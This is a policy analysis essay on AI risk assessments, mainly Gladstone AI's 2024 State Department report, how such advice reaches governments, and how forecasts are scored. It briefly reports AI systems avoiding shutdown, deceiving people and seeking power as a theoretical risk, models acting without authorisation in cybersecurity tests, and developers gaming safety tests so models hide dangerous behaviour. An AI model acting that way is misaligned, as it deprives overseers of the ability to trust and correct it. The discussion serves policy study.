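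An assessor who expected the first country with AGI to gain lasting dominance would change the advice on diplomacy more than the advice on the backup. They would expect open-weight models to fall behind, so they would advise the minister to trade the digital tax for guaranteed access now, while Washington still wanted something from Belmark. An assessor who expected other countries to keep pace would advise keeping the tax and waiting. Either could recommend the one-day test, and neither would have a reason to delay deciding who may order the hospitals to switch.

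## Gladstone AI's assessment for the US State Department

Gladstone AI's report to the US State Department is one of the few commissioned assessments of AI risk that outsiders can follow from the contract to the government's response. The company's founders, brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, began briefing American officials in 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many officials agreed that the risks were serious but thought another department was responsible. Late that year, the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which also deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, accepted the job.

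Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran Gladstone at the time, briefed the bureau on AI. In October 2022, after these briefings, the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract, worth $250,000 according to public records. The company had therefore helped persuade its customer that the study was needed. This is common in consulting, but it makes the contract weaker evidence that the government was already alarmed.

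Gladstone AI delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and released it on 11 March. According to a notice on the first page, the authors' views are not those of the State Department or the US government.

### Two dangers and a race

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), in *Defense in Depth*, focus on two dangers. The first is weaponisation, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. The second is loss of control, in which an AGI escapes all human efforts to contain it. They define AGI as a system that outperforms people in every economically or strategically relevant field.

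Gladstone AI's argument about control resembles Mitre's, but adds that gaining power and deceiving people, as well as avoiding shutdown, would help a system reach almost any goal. VentureBeat quotes Gladstone's view that a misaligned AGI is a risk "simply because it is a highly competent optimizer".

In 2024 this argument was mostly theoretical, as Gladstone AI conceded. There is now some direct evidence for it, but none of lasting resistance to human control. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation during cybersecurity tests.

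Harris and colleagues think competition among developers makes both dangers worse. The first company to build AGI can expect most of the profits, so every company has a strong reason to hurry and little immediate reason to pay for safety or security measures that earn nothing. Weak security could let a foreign state steal a model and use it against the United States. A company that slowed down alone would fall behind, so Harris and colleagues conclude that the government has to intervene.

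### Evidence from anonymous insiders

Gladstone AI spent 13 months on the assessment and spoke to more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts and staff at the leading AI developers. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that the team sought out sceptics as well as worried researchers. The team also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in its analysis and recommendations.

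Some of Gladstone AI's evidence came from unnamed people at AI companies. One complained that their employer had a lax approach to safety and did not want to slow down. Another feared that their company could not contain the AGI it expected to build soon. According to a second article in TIME, an expert with direct knowledge of one developer judged that it was gaming its safety tests. A developer that knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and teaching the model to hide dangerous behaviour is easier than removing that behaviour. Gladstone AI therefore advised regulators not to rely heavily on such tests.

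The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, since they expected to lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. But their anonymity means readers cannot tell whether several complaints concern the same company, or whether a source had a grudge. The sample probably also leaned towards worried people, since Jeremie Harris described the project as a clearing house for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their employers would avoid catastrophe.

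Critics noticed this at once. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI developer Cohere, endorsed a post that apparently dismissed the interviews as an unscientific survey. *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) shares most of the authors' fears but also finds the interviews unconvincing. A sceptic could assume that the three people quoted on the lack of safeguards were the most worried of the 200. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of those asked thought their company was unprepared.

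This objection defeats any claim about how common such worries were, but it matters less for specific allegations. One interviewee described a developer testing a new autonomous agent without any monitoring. An allegation like that needs only one honest witness, and the State Department could have asked for the company's name and checked.

Other evidence supports the assessment's general picture of concern within the field. Fortune cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher saw a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter shows that concern had become widespread, but it cannot confirm what an anonymous source alleged about one company years earlier.

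Gladstone AI also asked people at the developers how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their estimates ranged from 4 to 20 percent. No such catastrophe occurred, but this is weak evidence against the estimates, because even the highest implied an 80 percent chance that none would. The question was also vague. Mowshowitz asked whether an AI campaign that swung an American presidential election would have counted.

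### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues group their recommendations into five "lines of effort":

1. **Interim safeguards.** For the first one to three years, an AI observatory would follow the field, a task force would oversee temporary safety rules for developers, and the government would control the supply of advanced chips.
2. **Preparedness.** Officials would receive training, agree on warning signs and write contingency plans.
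3. **Research.** The government would pay for work on AI safety and develop technical standards.
4. **Law.** From about the fourth year, a Frontier AI Systems Administration would license the development and use of powerful models. Companies would face civil and criminal liability, and the government would have emergency powers.
5. **International rules.** A treaty would extend these safeguards abroad, an International AI Agency would verify compliance, and the United States and its allies would jointly control the chip supply.

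The temporary rules come first because Congress might take years to create an agency. Preparedness and research would be useful under almost any view of AI, though preparedness includes training officials, a service Gladstone sells.

Most of the controversy concerned the fourth line. The agency would forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of compute, and would require permission above a lower amount. The assessment also recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers needed to run them, possibly with prison for offenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, asked TIME whether open-source developers would simply move to Europe. Edouard Harris replied that publication is irreversible, and that if someone turns a published model into a weapon, "all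 you can do is just take the damage".

An American ban, however, would not stop a Chinese company from publishing such a model. A treaty might, and that would hurt a country like Belmark, whose planned backup depends on a downloadable model. Mowshowitz also asked why China would sign a treaty designed by the United States and its allies, and found no answer in the plan. He thought the plan also left out the best arguments against regulation, which are that governments often regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their own advantage. He still preferred the plan's general approach to doing nothing.

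### Where to set the ceiling

To set its limits, the agency would start from a "breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the best existing one. The authors' example was 18 months for a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds, so the agency would have to keep an actor's computing speed below:

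*2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4.7 × 10⁷) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second*

An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip at the time, can perform almost 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If training used 40 percent of that speed, the limit would be about 1,100 chips.

If better methods halved the compute needed each year, then after two years the same 1,100 chips could train a model equal to GPT-4 in four and a half months. To keep the training time at 18 months, the agency would have to cut the limit to about 280 chips, and keep cutting it. Gladstone AI recognised this problem and suggested that the agency explore blocking the publication of research on efficiency, but conceded that this might harm American industry and prove unworkable. A commenter on Mowshowitz's review added that a limit on compute would itself encourage researchers to find ways to use less.

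Gladstone AI calls for "defence in depth", which means using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. If three independent controls each missed 20 percent of dangerous projects, together they would miss only 0.8 percent. But the plan's chip controls, licences and treaty all assume that dangerous systems need many advanced chips. If that stopped being true, all three could fail together. As a partial remedy, the example rules would apply strict controls to any model that scored 70 percent on a broad exam called MMLU, even if it had used little compute. Gladstone had warned, however, that developers can game tests.

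In the same example, regulation begins at 10²³ calculations, tightens at 10²⁴ and becomes a prohibition at 10²⁵. By the estimate above, GPT-4 already exceeded that last limit, although TIME understood the example to set it just above GPT-4. Mowshowitz supported the tiers but thought such low thresholds would drive AI development abroad, and he would not prohibit anything below 10²⁷. One of the report's authors replied that the numbers only illustrated the method, because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the examples as proposals anyway.

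A ceiling of 10²⁵ would probably have outlawed every leading model since. Models of GPT-4's ability have not caused a catastrophe, even though some are free to download, so with hindsight the example ceiling looks far too low. Gladstone AI could answer that nobody knew this in 2024, and that irreversible risks call for a wide margin of safety. That is a reasonable argument for having a ceiling, but it does not help an official choose between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷. That choice requires at least a rough estimate of how much each ceiling would reduce the risk and what it would cost, and Gladstone AI considered the degree of risk highly uncertain.

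### From report to campaign

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out. On the day of its release he launched Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates). It aimed to get an AI safety law passed by the end of 2024. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the super PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone, that Gladstone had no part in the timing, and that the State Department had wanted a neutral source of expert analysis. Beall connected the two more closely when he praised the report and added, "now, the real work begins".

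The timing gave opponents an easy reason to dismiss the analysis, though it does not show that the analysis was biased. The campaign missed its goal, since Congress passed no such law in 2024. Opponents of regulation later raised far more than the "millions" Beall had hoped for. Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours light regulation, and its affiliates had raised over $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Beall now handles relations with Congress and the executive branch for the AI Policy Network, according to his Federation of American Scientists biography.

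The Harris brothers kept working for government customers. In its June 2024 guide for Congress, Gladstone AI proposed that developers demonstrate a model's safety before they start to build it and that whistleblowers receive legal protection. The company said that most of its revenue came from government and that it took no money from donors or venture capitalists. This funding avoids dependence on AI developers but gives the company a financial interest in official demand for its advice.

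### A project to build superintelligence

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) asked how a government-backed project to build superintelligence could succeed. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data centre worth about $2 billion with former special forces soldiers. One soldier thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The method is redacted in the published copy, so outside engineers cannot check the claim. But Harris and Harris estimate that a fix would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which would be worth spending even if the danger were much smaller than they believe.

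Gladstone AI recommends that the United States first delay China's progress, including through offensive operations, then secure its own laboratories, and only then work towards a superintelligence it can control. The Department of Energy would supervise the project, but private companies would do most of the work. Oversight would be based partly on the command system for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could use the technology unchecked.

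This is a considerable change from 2024, when the brothers' plan was meant to lead to a treaty. They now consider cooperation with China unrealistic until chips can monitor their own use and be shut down remotely, which they think is years away. They say no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation seriously. But people whose job is to compete with China are a poor sample for that question, and the two governments have since opened a dialogue on AI.

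The brothers argue that a longer American lead would allow more time to solve the problem of control. But in 2024 they blamed competition for the neglect of safety, and they expect a national project to make China speed up. They answer that China would try to steal or sabotage American work anyway. This is a strong reason to protect American data centres but a weaker reason to attack Chinese ones, because an attack could start the conflict they fear.

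Some of their evidence is also open to challenge. They value a Chinese investment plan of one trillion yuan at $275 billion by adjusting for China's lower prices, whereas the ordinary exchange rate gives $137 billion. The adjustment is reasonable for wages and construction, but it overstates what the money can buy if much of it is spent on imported chips. They also claim that America has no real lead until it secures its laboratories. But China's best models were still some months behind in December 2026, which would be surprising if China could take and use whatever it wanted, although a shortage of chips may explain part of the gap.

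### What Washington did

The State Department did not tell TIME whether the bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors, so the outcome of the decision that the study was meant to inform is unknown. The fate of the wider recommendations is easier to trace:

| Recommendation | US policy by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on training compute | None | Rejected |
| Federal licensing agency | None, but the government holds back some models | Partial substitute, probably for other reasons |
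| Ban on publishing powerful models | Official encouragement of open models | Rejected |
| Tighter chip controls | Tightened, then partly reversed | Began before the report |
| Safety standards and testing | A federal testing centre | Began before the report |
| Binding safety law | State laws only | Partly adopted, by states |
| Treaty and international agency | None | Not adopted |

Allen had predicted that Washington would not ban large training runs "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that shocks would come, and they did, but Washington still did not impose a ban. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because China would not pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The idea of a threshold survives in a proposal by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, to limit specific kinds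 of automated AI research. Such limits would be less vulnerable to improvements in efficiency than a limit on compute.

Chip controls show that a simple match between advice and policy can be misleading. Washington first restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month the bureau invited bids. The Biden administration proposed much broader limits in January 2025, but President Trump withdrew them, and CNAS (2025) describes his policy as actively promoting American AI abroad. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encourages open models, the opposite of what Gladstone advised. The plan binds companies very little, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, classifies it as applying mainly to the government.

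Federal testing has a similar history. President Biden ordered work on testing standards in October 2023, while Gladstone was still writing its report. Trump revoked that order, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation still evaluates models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making the centre the main federal body for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that the proposal appeared one day after a new executive order on advanced AI and alongside a bipartisan draft law. By then, Gladstone's report was over two years old, and companies, states and both parties had their own reasons to act.

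In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported that the administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified, while three states had passed safety laws and Congress was still considering its own. Blocking releases this way is the closest thing to Gladstone's licensing system so far, although no licensing law has been passed. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws and the break-in by OpenAI's agents are more likely causes than Gladstone's 2024 report. The practice also lacks the safeguards Gladstone proposed. An agency would have written rules for developers to follow, and a company halted by an emergency order could have sued for its losses if the order proved unjustified.

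## How assessments reach governments

Gladstone gave its advice to the State Department under a contract. Some later American policies resembled that advice, but nobody has shown that it caused them. An outsider tracing that kind of influence has to find out how the work reached officials and what they did differently because of it.

### Routes into government

A paid commission like Gladstone's is the most direct route, because officials have agreed on the question and are waiting for the answer. The government usually controls who sees the report, so outsiders know little about most commissions.

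In a joint exercise, officials take part in the assessment. On 26 March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on the Canadian AI scenarios. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sent them a background paper in advance and later invited their comments on a draft of the report. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Officials could therefore speak more freely, but readers can't tell whether a recommendation came from an intelligence officer or an AI company.

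Ideas can also reach a government second-hand this way. One of the workshop's recommendations is to consider protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota support it by citing Hendrycks and colleagues, who had proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They also cite the Harris brothers on the checks needed to stop one person or group from taking control of AI. An official in Ottawa could have picked up either idea without reading the original.

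Private organisations do not need a contract to reach governments through briefings, testimony and simulation games. Mitre's testimony to the Senate is on the public record, but senators do not run the departments that would have to carry out his advice. The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France made senior officials decide what to do, which they may well remember longer than a report. Outsiders can check much less about such games than about testimony, because the published accounts usually keep the players anonymous.

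Some officials collect published work systematically. The Council of the EU's *Prospects for 2026* (2026), by the Council's in-house research team, condenses 35 outlooks by newspapers, think tanks, consultancies and research institutes, including Eurasia Group, the accounting and consulting firm EY, and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The team wanted at least two independent sources for each prediction and marked the exceptions. One exception is Eurasia Group's warning that AI companies could adopt business models that endanger social and political stability. The warning takes up one sentence, which briefly gives the firm's reasoning and omits its ranking of the risk. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are the authors' own and not an official Council position.

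The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists BlackRock's dashboard as a resource and briefly describes its inputs and outputs. The listing is not evidence that anyone protects critical infrastructure differently because of the dashboard.

People also bring ideas with them when they change jobs. Before joining RAND, Chorev was principal deputy director of the State Department's policy planning staff, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Remler led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden and took part in talks with China before he wrote about Chinese AI for CNAS. Such former officials know which office has to approve a proposal and what its staff will object to.

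Other former officials mainly serve companies. Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser, founded the consultancy American Global Strategies with Alexander Gray, a former chief of staff of the National Security Council. On its website, *Political Risk Consulting Firm Navigating Complex Global Risks*, the firm offers to interpret policy for executives, so its knowledge flows mostly from government to business. Consultants can also pass their clients' concerns to former colleagues, but those conversations rarely leave a public record.

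### Inside a foreign ministry

Ministries seldom publish their advice to ministers, because much of it draws on secret material. Belmark can illustrate the usual steps. The assessor's page goes to a foreign ministry official who covers economic security. She asks the embassy in Washington whether US officials are drafting a licence rule for AI services, and asks the intelligence service whether Beijing plans to stop Chinese developers from publishing their best models.

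Each source has weaknesses. The embassy's contacts may tell diplomats what they want Belmark to believe. Intelligence may be fragmentary, and the official can't show it to hospital managers. The outside assessment may be based on less information than either, but she can send it to anyone, including the hospitals and banks that would have to make the backup work.

She also has to check whether her sources are independent. The embassy and the intelligence service might both give the same warning as the assessor's most worried forecaster, that Washington may demand less trade with China. Three warnings look much stronger than one, but they may all come from the same former American trade official. This matters a great deal to Belmark because that forecaster's estimate of 15 percent lifts the average above the level at which the full backup pays for itself.

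Even a convinced foreign minister can't do most of what the assessor recommends. The foreign minister can warn Washington before Belmark installs a Chinese model, but the health minister has to connect the emergency departments, and the finance minister controls the money and the digital tax. If the assessment goes only to the foreign ministry, the foreign minister will probably do no more than write to the other two. In November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced one remedy, a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

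Timing can matter as much as quality. If Belmark's finance ministry settles its budget in April and the AI contracts come up for renewal in September, an assessment that arrives in May is too late for both unless the government has money in reserve. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a real case in which Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, urged Trump's team to continue the AI talks with China during the change of administration after the 2024 election, but found them not particularly interested. American officials took up the idea more than a year later, after the debut of Claude Mythos Preview. Sullivan was well informed and in the best position to give this advice, but it had little effect until an event changed officials' minds.

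When an opportunity to act arises, ministers need a proposal they can approve quickly. A recommendation to "reduce dependence on foreign AI" would lead to another study. A draft order that names who may switch hospitals to a backup system, with a price and a date for the first test, could go to cabinet the same week.

### A test for influence

Assessors like to claim influence, and governments have reasons to hide it or to exaggerate it. A graded test makes such claims easier to check:

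| Grade | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read | An official responsible for the subject read the assessment | Emails, attendance lists or the official's own account |
| Cited | A government document or speech named it | The document or speech |
| Adopted | The government later did what it recommended | Dates, and a match in specific details |
| Adopted because of it | Without it, the government would have acted differently or later | Drafts or witnesses, and no better explanation |

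An assessment need not pass through the grades in order. Officials may adopt an idea without naming its source, or cite a report to defend a decision they have already made. The test also misses cases where an assessment led a government not to act. By this test, the Council's research team cited Eurasia Group and CISA cited BlackRock, but neither citation is evidence of adoption.

The hardest step is showing that a government adopted a policy because a report recommended it, since some matches will occur by chance. If 40 outside reports each recommend one of five policies, with eight reports backing each, then eight will match whichever one the government chooses, even if no official read any of them. A match on an unusual detail is better evidence of influence. If Washington had set a limit on compute using Gladstone's "breakout timeline", few people would have doubted where the method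 came from. Tighter chip controls are much weaker evidence, because many others wanted them too.

### Chip export controls

In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security greatly widened the US chip controls of October 2022. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on model weights, and gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the bureau later announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply the requirements that were about to take effect.

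The rule's official abstract describes the new controls but not the research behind them. The bureau issued the rule as an interim one and asked for comments. A final version would probably have included the bureau's answers to those comments, letting outsiders see which arguments officials accepted, but the rule was rescinded before one was issued.

Gladstone's report came too late to have caused the 2022 controls. The January 2025 rule came after the report and loosely resembled what Gladstone had recommended. The rule controlled exports of model weights, while Gladstone had urged the government to consider stopping developers from publishing them.

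Officials and assessors can also agree because an official later became an assessor. Sullivan was national security adviser when Washington introduced and later widened the controls. His 2026 essay with Feldman supports strict controls in the first of its eight worlds. Someone who knew only that the essay agreed with Biden's policy could easily get the direction of influence wrong.

Some recent decisions have gone against the advice of assessors, including Anthropic, who want stricter controls. Asked in May 2026 about reports that Washington had cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to several Chinese companies, Treasury Secretary Bessent said there had been "a lot of back and forth" (Avcioglu 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a late addition to Trump's delegation to Beijing. His presence shows that he had the kind of access to the president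 that think tanks want, but not that he changed the decision.

This evidence supports a grade no higher than "adopted" for outside analysis of chip controls, and supports that grade only if a general match between the analysis and the rule counts as adoption. The drafters' emails or memoirs could justify a higher grade, as could early drafts of the rule that reproduced an outside proposal in detail.

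### The US–China dialogue

Officials have attributed the dialogue between Washington and Beijing to shared alarm over Mythos, which they told the Los Angeles Times had prompted discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. The speed of the change makes this believable. In the same article, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies observed that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. On 20 September, Bessent announced that the dialogue existed and that the United States had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. Six days later, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to set up a channel.

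Several assessors had wanted something like the planned incident line. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency games in 2025 wished a private channel to Beijing had been set up before the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a crisis communications system that would keep working in a conflict. In September, three of the institute's staff discussed the planned line in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

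However, American and Chinese leaders had already discussed an emergency channel for AI at Woodside, California, in 2023, two years before RAND's games. Their officials met in Switzerland in 2024, where the Chinese side treated American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. RAND and the Institute may have kept the idea under discussion or influenced the channel's design, but so far the only evidence of a connection is the timing and a general resemblance.

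People can also easily mistake public comment on a negotiation for involvement in it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* quotes George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, who considered the September meeting a success. His comment came after the meeting and is not evidence that his firm advised either side.

Bessent expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both aims are too common to trace to a particular source. In NDTV Profit's *US-China AI Deal To Open Communication 'Hotline'; Trump To Take Final Call*, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer says chip controls were not part of the notification proposal. The channel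 therefore can't be credited to advice on chips.

Anthropic influenced this diplomacy mainly through the capabilities of its model, Mythos. In its geopolitical paper on 2028, Anthropic asked Washington to tighten controls on China, but the first visible diplomatic result of Mythos was a conversation with China.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, has a much better documented origin. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with Trump. Huang helped win the other executives'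 support.

Gold had three sources. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets, and Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources added that Huang and administration officials helped to shape the text. Still, a circulated draft, several witnesses and a gap of about a week between idea and signature make a strong case, the highest grade in the test, that the accord would have been different without Zuckerberg.

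Zuckerberg's draft was not a geopolitical assessment, however, and he runs one of the companies the accord covers. It succeeded partly because it was easy to use. It was one page long, had the support of several chief executives, and was ready for a meeting already in Trump's diary. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. At signing it had no penalties or timetable. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

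Outside evaluation was already a common proposal, so its inclusion in the accord is not evidence of any particular think tank's influence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The White House probably wanted an agreement that month because of those failures, and Zuckerberg's draft explains the accord's terms.

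Outsiders know much less about the federal government's framework for reviewing frontier AI systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by advocacy groups in September, asks Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders can't compare its details with earlier proposals, so an assessor who influenced the framework would struggle to prove having done so.

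### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that the AI Security Institute, a government body, had briefed him by letter on the growing risks, and that he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

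The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The letter probably did not give Burnham the idea of using the G20. By 22 September he had already promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency, according to *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026) in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. He linked the announcement to a meeting that King Charles had convened the week before, and modelled his approach on the small working groups the G20 formed during the 2008 financial crisis. The letter explains the urgency of his November speech better than it explains his choice of the G20.

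Private advice was available earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, published a piece on AI policy for Burnham in July, the week he took office. Krasodomski of Chatham House also recommended using the G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI. Any advice that prompted the choice of the G20 had to reach Burnham or his staff before 22 September. Both pieces match his decision, but for now no documented link shows that either influenced it.

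Amodei is a stronger candidate because Burnham spoke to him two days before the speech. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* compares Burnham's guardrails with the principles in Amodei's November essay, which include risk assessments, auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development. Both men want independent checks, but so do many others, and Burnham's guardrails leave out managing the pace, the most distinctive item on Amodei's list. The call may have changed how worried Burnham was, if it changed anything.

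Companies could also have influenced the plan through the AI Security Institute, which works closely with the leading developers and relies on them for some of its information. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Unlike the four broad guardrails, technical standards are detailed enough for outsiders to compare with earlier private proposals.

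## Checking accuracy and independence

A government that has acted on an assessment should later check whether the forecasts were right. It should also find out who paid for the work and whether the money influenced the conclusions. Some assessors review their own forecasts. In *Hold us accountable*, Bremmer wrote that an honest analyst looks back at past forecasts and admits the mistakes, and Eurasia Group's media arm has reviewed the firm's recent lists. *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026), by the geopolitical forecasting firm Stratfor, calls a transparent record of accuracy essential, but the firm shows the grades only to subscribers.

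### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who give probabilities often measure their accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

*Brier score = (probability − outcome)²*

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose two forecasters advised Belmark on three events in 2027:

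| Event | Happened? | Bold forecaster | Score | Cautious forecaster | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington requires licences for AI sales to foreign governments | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| One of Belmark's two suppliers leaves | No | 10% | 0.01 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The best open-weight model falls more than a year behind | No | 90% | 0.81 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.28 | | 0.18 |

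The bold forecaster came closer on two of the three events but has the worse average, 0.28, because squaring the errors penalises confident mistakes heavily. That is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50 percent every time. But if the open-weight model had fallen behind, the bold forecaster would have averaged 0.01 and the cautious one 0.11, so three events are far too few for Belmark to judge which forecaster to trust.

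The score rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

It is much less useful for the six-month cut-off. In a year without one, the forecaster who said 2 percent would score 0.0004 and the one who said 15 percent would score 0.0225, so both would look excellent. Even if the true chance were 15 percent a year, Belmark would have about a one in five chance of going ten years without a cut-off. The assessor would do better to ask the same people about many smaller, more frequent events, such as short outages and trade disputes, and see who is accurate about those.

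Many published warnings can't be given a Brier score. In its 2025 entry on AI, Eurasia Group wrote that "the risks and collateral damage from unbound AI will multiply". The sentence contains no probability and no specific event. Readers would also have to guess which harms count and whether "multiply" means twice or ten times as many, so they could disagree about whether the warning came true. A scorable version might be, "By 31 December 2025, a government will attribute losses of more than $1 billion to a single failure or misuse of an AI system (10 percent)."

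Forecasting questions are hard to write clearly enough to score. World Monitor, a small service that tracks geopolitical events, voided 92 of the 124 forecasts it had closed, or 74 percent, because their criteria were too vague to judge. It publishes its Brier scores, which measure forecast error, by subject. The remaining 32 forecasts averaged 0.111 on cyber events but 0.286 on infrastructure, which is worse than answering 50 percent every time.

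Other assessors count how many of their forecasts came true. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The grading is public and the misses are easy to find, which is more than most assessors offer. But the forecasts have no probabilities attached, so readers cannot tell whether a hit rate of 48 percent is impressive, as it would be for long shots, or poor, as it would be for near-certainties.

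### What research on experts has found

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political experts and compared them with what happened. Many intelligent and well-informed experts have trouble doing better than random guesses, according to *About this Issue*, Cato Unbound's introduction to a debate on the subject.

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models from game theory, accepts this result. In *Judging Judgment* (2010), he argues that experts know an unusual number of facts, but that their training does not teach them to turn facts into predictions. During the Cold War, liberals and conservatives knew the same facts about nuclear arsenals, but liberals predicted that arms control would prevent a catastrophe, while conservatives expected better weapons and firm alliances to do so.

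He would judge a forecasting method by whether it does better than the alternatives, whether its makers have tested it on outcomes they did not know in advance, and whether other people can learn to use it with the same success. His own models have a mixed record. One predicted European Union decisions better than its rivals in 1994 but worse in a larger test in 2006. He reports that a newer version beat the same rivals on the 2006 data, but those outcomes were already on record, so this is weaker evidence than a fresh forecast. He is also judging his own work, although a prominent supporter of a rival method co-wrote most of the comparisons. Few published assessments of AI would pass his third test, because an outsider cannot repeat a judgement that analysts reached by discussion.

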